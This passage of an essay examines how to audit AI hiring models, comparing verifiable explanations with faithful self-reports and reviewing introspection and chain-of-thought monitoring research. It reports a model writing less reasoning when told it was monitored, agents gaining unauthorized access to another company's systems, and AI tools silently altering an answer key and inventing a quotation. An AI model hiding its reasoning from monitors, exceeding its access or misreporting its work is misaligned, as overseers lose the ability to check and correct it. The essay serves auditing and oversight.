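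The responses for Arcuschin and colleagues' whole search for hidden biases would also cost only about a third of a cent per applicant if spread over a million applicants. Nobody could search one recruiter's decisions as thoroughly.

A test result from one copy of a model applies to every copy with the same weights, settings and instructions, while testing one recruiter reveals little about the next. Copies of one model are much more alike than any group of recruiters, which reverses Hill's contrast between uniform people and varied AI. But different instructions can change the result, so a developer can't clear the model for every employer with its own tests.

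Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. If seven in ten recruiters consider the accountant overqualified, she can apply to ten companies and expect about three interviews. If all ten use the same model, and it nearly always rejects people like her, she may get none. In this respect, the model is more like a hiring rule shared by ten companies than a single recruiter, and it makes sense to check such a rule before applying it so widely.

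Testing people can also wrong them. Testing the recruiter this thoroughly would require an employer to deceive him with hundreds of fake applications and perhaps record his brain activity. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. That right could justify a different standard even if people and machines were equally opaque.

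A very demanding standard for AI could lead companies to go back to recruiters whom nobody tests. Kleinberg and colleagues report that an algorithm for deciding which defendants in New York to release before trial could, in principle, reduce the number jailed by 42% without increasing crime. Banning such an algorithm until someone could explain it completely might keep many people in jail unnecessarily. Editing résumés and rerunning a model takes so little work that requiring it is unlikely to drive companies back to untested recruiters. Requiring a cryptographic proof of every reply is harder to justify, because the proof takes far more computation than the reply itself.

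The duty also depends on who can do the testing. A small company that screens 20 job applicants a year may not be able to afford an audit, and it usually can't inspect a closed model's activations. The developer can do much of the testing once for all its customers. Each employer can keep records and test the effects of its own instructions, or hire someone to do so.

The same premise can also mean that companies should demand more of people. When a recruiter overrides a model's recommendation, the software can record both decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that this shows exactly where a person intervened. If most of his overrides reject applicants over 50, the company has a reason to investigate him that it might not have had without the model.

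## Verifiability or faithful self-report as the standard

If a company should test its screening model more than it tests its recruiters, someone has to decide what the model must do to pass. There are two obvious candidates:

- Verifiability: when the model explains a rejection, someone independent of the company must be able to test the explanation.
- Faithful self-report: the explanation must name whatever produced the rejection.

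A model can meet either requirement without the other. It could give the accountant a false reason that an auditor can refute, or the true reason after the company has deleted the records needed to confirm it.

Both requirements need more detail. No explanation names every influence, so a faithfulness rule might cover only factors whose removal would change the rejection rate by at least 10 percentage points. A verifiability rule would have to specify how long companies keep records and who may use them. It would also have to rule out explanations such as "not a good fit", which are too vague to refute by editing the résumé.

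### A test that doesn't depend on honesty

If the standard is verifiability, an auditor doesn't have to trust the model or assume that it knows why it acted. For example, Anthropic never settled whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic's reruns showed that a reminder of the rules usually stopped the model, while signs that the system was real barely changed what it did.

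It is also easy to show that a company has failed a verifiability standard, because it can't produce the records or can't rerun the decision. A regulator couldn't enforce a faithfulness standard without some kind of verification, since someone has to test an explanation to show that it is unfaithful. Companies could start keeping the necessary records now, but no developer knows how to build a model whose explanations are reliably faithful.

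But a company could satisfy a verifiability rule while its model gave thousands of applicants false explanations, if nobody tested them. It could also train the model to make only claims that are easy to confirm but uninformative. For example, "We would have rejected you if you had no accounting qualification" is probably true of everyone who applied.

### What a faithful explanation would add

Editing a résumé tests only the details the auditor thinks to change. A résumé contains hundreds of details, and the auditor may never try the one that mattered, but a faithful explanation would identify it. Faithful explanations are even more useful outside hiring. For example, if a coding agent writes insecure code, the cause could be almost anything in a very long conversation.

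The accountant also needs her answer in words. If she learns that 25 years of experience counted against her, she can leave her early jobs off the next application or explain why she would stay. Her lawyer could learn the same thing from a table of rejection rates for edited résumés, but only if someone had chosen the right edits.

Explanations are also cheap. Arcuschin and colleagues paid about 0.15 cents per response, and at that price a million explanations would cost around $1,500. Detecting a 5-point effect of a single feature takes about 3,140 runs, so doing this test separately for each of a million applicants would cost nearly $5 million.

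All of this assumes that the explanations are faithful. A false explanation would point the auditor to the wrong feature and give the accountant bad advice. The experiments with planted hints suggest that explanations are often false or incomplete, so researchers have tried to train models to explain themselves better.

### Training models on measured outcomes

CHIVE, which finds odd behavior and investigates it by editing prompts, produces suitable training data because each explanation comes with edits and their measured effects. Its developers had already found that interpretability tools didn't help predict those effects. They then trained models on the data in two ways. In the first, the model saw one of its own odd behaviors and one edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. In the second, it had to write a report explaining the behavior, including edits that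 would test its explanation.

The yes-or-no training made both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B better at predicting the effects of edits. The improvement carried over to planted hints, which the training data hadn't targeted. The larger model had carried out the investigations of its own behavior, so it wasn't merely learning from a stronger model.

The reports are closer to what the accountant needs, but the results for them were weak. When the researchers asked the models why they had given an answer, only the larger model became noticeably better at mentioning a hint when the hint had mattered. Its score rose from 0.59, not far above chance, to 0.68. The researchers also gave the reports to other models that predicted the effects of edits, and found that the reports improved the predictions of weak predictors but worsened those of strong ones.

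The team then tested for privileged access. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on the same data about Qwen3-8B's behavior, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. Llama also had no advantage over Qwen in predicting Llama's behavior. All the trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. They had probably learned which kinds of edit tend to matter, which any capable outsider could also learn.

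Nisbett and Wilson thought people were in much the same position, but in a study by Morris and colleagues, the people making the choices did better than observers. Other results for models are mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when models predicted the effects of hints, but Belinda Li and colleagues found one with the same two models, Qwen and Llama. The CHIVE team doesn't know why the results differ.

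If the negative result holds, a company has little reason to prefer the screening model's own account of its decisions. An auditor could train a separate model on those decisions and get equally good predictions from a source the company doesn't control.

### Evidence of a link between deciding and explaining

Two other studies suggest that a model's explanations can depend on the same internal processes as its decisions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a particular cue, such as a hint. The target predictions came from the model's behavior before training. But training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so some targets no longer matched the model's behavior.

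Suppose the model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, but after training answers B both times. The model learned from its training data that removing hints like this one changes its answer, which is no longer true. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments about personal conflicts and 63% for refusals of requests.

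Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one run into another. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. In another experiment, they trained the model on answers to nonsense questions but not on explanations of those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time. A version that had not been trained on the questions could explain the retrained model's answers only at chance level.

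The effect disappeared unless training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, and each model learned to explain only one kind of cue. It is unclear how accurate the training explanations need to be. One experiment suggested that at least 70% had to match the model's current behavior, yet explanations based on Llama's behavior also worked for Qwen, although they initially matched Qwen's behavior in only 53% of cases.

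In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences about five attributes. For example, the model might learn from the correct choices that Gregor Samsa cares a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute. They did not train their main models to explain anything.

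Partway through training, the model already chose well. The preferences that Atkinson and colleagues inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences it acted on. With more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences were random, so the model couldn't have used common sense to report them accurately. Smaller Qwen models trained the same way learned to choose well but not to report accurately.

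To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well. In each pair, one model reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports came partly from the process that made the choices. However, the scores overlapped too much to identify an individual model as accurate or inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues also note that a model could be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately through a process unrelated to the one that made its choices.

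These findings are compatible with the CHIVE result because the studies made different comparisons. The CHIVE team compared a model with an outsider trained on the same data, and studied causes that were in the prompts, where the outsider could read them. Guo and colleagues compared a model's explanations with its own earlier and later behavior. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models whose preferences existed only in the weights. A model's explanation could share a cause with its decision and still be no more accurate than a good outsider's guess.

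The accountant's case partly resembles each. The facts about her are in her résumé, but the model's general attitude to long experience is in its weights. Identifying that attitude would require either a record of the model's past decisions or some ability of the model to report what training had put there.

### The model that talked most about stereotypes

A thoughtful-sounding explanation is not a sign of good judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the teenager's answer was the most formal. Lee asked the models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices.

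DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, compared with 33% for guessing, and reported an average confidence of 88%. Both figures were the worst of the six models. Yet its explanations were also the most self-critical. Of the 114 it gave, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 used "stereotype" or a related word. Claude Fable 5, which got 94% right when it saw the answers without any context, used such words in 18 of 96 explanations.

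The experiment itself produces part of this contrast, because a model that makes more mistakes has more stereotyping to report. But GPT-4o got only 25% right, almost as bad as DeepSeek, and used such words in only 2 of 114 explanations, so the amount of self-criticism depends on more than the number of mistakes. Lee used only three texts and counted words without checking whether each explanation was true. DeepSeek may really have relied on stereotypes, in which case the explanations it gave after Lee told it the answers were accurate.

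A faithfulness rule would therefore not prevent bad decisions. If the screening model wrote "I rejected her because she is probably in her late forties", it would meet the standard, even though the accountant would have strong grounds for a complaint.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Auditors have relied on chains of thought because the chains are available for every decision and often show a plan. OpenAI found that longer chains are easier to monitor, and that monitoring chains of thought works far better than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

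GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year, is much better at changing its written reasoning when instructed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that with chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol at 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking at 1.7%. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning. OpenAI says this doesn't mean Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol.

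Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the model passes information from later layers back to earlier ones, so it can use some layers twice before producing a token. In one independent test, its odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The critics are more worried that later models will use more of this looping.

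The trend started before Astra. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, that length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. According to the business magazine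 Inc. Russia, they also point out that control over written reasoning doesn't prove deception. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Cost can also discourage companies from using models that are easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which a company handling millions of requests may not want to pay for.

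Outside OpenAI, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers must not gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinize their models.

For long, complicated tasks this is a serious loss. It may matter less in hiring, where auditors never had good reason to expect the important reasoning to be written down. If recruiters spend about six seconds on a résumé, a model that can do several minutes' worth of human reasoning without writing could easily form a view of the accountant before it writes anything. An auditor can still change her college year and compare rejection rates, however much the model writes, but can't resample a chain of thought if the model writes only one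 word.

### Who can run the tests

If only the developer can test an explanation, everyone else has to trust its report of the result. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than *black-box* access, which lets them only send a model text and read its replies. They said auditors also need *white-box* access, which lets them study and change the model's weights and activations, and *outside-the-box* access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A developer could provide white-box access without handing over the weights, for example by having auditors work on its premises.

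The easiest way to test the accountant's rejection is to send edited résumés through the employer's own setup, which takes only black-box access. The employer would have to give an auditor that access, because testing the developer's public model would miss the effect of the employer's instructions. The employer may worry that applicants would use such access to work out what helps a résumé pass, which is a reason to limit it to an auditor. Resampling and interventions on activations still depend on the developer when the weights are closed.

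Some outsiders have had deeper access since 2024, mostly because developers agreed to it. AISI tests models before release. OpenAI invited METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Such arrangements can be fragile. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October, was responsible for coordinating with METR. Understanding AI quotes him as writing that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI accused the three of a significant breach of trust and said it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a developer can easily limit an outside investigation that needs its employees to speak freely.

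In a letter to the UK's prime minister on November 30, AISI's leaders warned that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to them. Inc. Russia, which describes the letter, adds that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards on monitoring and transparency, which would help most with companies that already want to cooperate.

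Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it doesn't need a developer's invitation to investigate. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

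These powers are strong, but the Commission would be unlikely to use them for the accountant, because they are meant for checking whether developers meet their obligations and for investigating risks across the EU. To settle whether an employer rejected her because of her age, she would need a rule requiring the employer to keep the records and let someone test them.

### Self-reports as claims to be tested

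The two standards work better together. Under a mixed standard, the model would have to explain each decision specifically enough to be tested, the company would have to keep whatever is needed to test those explanations, and an independent auditor would test a random sample of them. The US Supreme Court similarly treated the prosecutors' reasons in *Foster v. Chatman* as claims to be tested.

Suppose the screening model writes that the accountant's rejection rate would have been at least 20 percentage points lower if she had five years of experience. The auditor runs her original résumé and a version with five years of experience 1,000 times each, for about $3, and counts the claim as false if the rate falls by less than 10 points. If the true drop were at least 20 points, the measured drop would almost never be that small by chance. Because the explanation names a specific detail to test,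 the auditor doesn't have to test hundreds of others.

The auditor can test a random sample of explanations instead of every applicant's. If 300 all pass, the share of false ones is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure in 95% of such samples (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Those tests would cost about $900.

An explanation can pass the test even if it omits the influence of the accountant's age. The auditor should therefore also vary age, race and sex in the sampled cases, whatever the model wrote, and search for influences nobody suspected. The auditor should recheck a failed test before anyone penalizes the company, because a backup reason can keep the rejection rate high even when the stated reason was real.

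This standard gives developers an incentive to train models to pass it. If a developer rewards explanations that survive reruns, the model may learn to give more accurate ones, and the CHIVE results suggest that some of this skill carries over to new kinds of question. But the model might also learn to choose safe, uninformative claims, or to make decisions that are easy to explain. Beauvois and Cambon's students described their judgments very accurately when they followed common-sense ideas about what should matter. A recruiter's model trained this way might become more predictable but worse at finding good accountants.

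A model might also behave differently if it can tell an audit from a real job application, and Astra's response to monitoring shows why that is a concern. Auditors can make audits harder to recognize by editing real résumés, choosing the edits only after the model has given its explanation, and keeping some kinds of test out of the developer's training data. Developers under commercial pressure may still find out what the tests look like, so auditors would have to keep changing them.

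At this scale, models would have to do most of the checking. They would write the edited résumés, judge whether an explanation mentions a feature and flag suspicious cases. Lee reports that during the work on the exam answers, AI tools made up a summary of a code review, altered an answer key without saying so and invented a quotation. Lee caught these errors by checking the work by hand. AISI warns in its letter that as AI does more of the research at AI companies, people won't be able to check it all, and errors that other AI systems miss could affect the next generation of models. An auditor can limit the problem by relying on counts of decisions wherever possible, since "reject" and "interview" need no interpretation, and by checking a sample of the rest by hand.

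Even honest checkers would be unable to verify some claims. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool supposedly reset their internal state to relieve strain, but it only returned a message saying the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. A neutral tool had a smaller effect.

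The ratings didn't track progress on the task. But Szeider accepts that they might have tracked something else, because reading about relief could have changed some real state inside the models. If the experiment were repeated, the ratings would drop under either explanation. Whether Mythos 5 was sincere is hard to test for the same reason. An auditor should record such claims as untested, and a company shouldn't be able to use them to meet the standard.

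An auditor can sometimes turn a claim about motives into a claim about decisions. If the screening model writes that it wanted to avoid hiring someone who would soon leave, the auditor can change the job to a six-month contract, where leaving early matters much less. If the model still rejects the accountant just as often, worry about her leaving probably had little to do with it. If it starts selecting her for interviews, the length of the job affected the decision, but this doesn't show that the model wanted anything.
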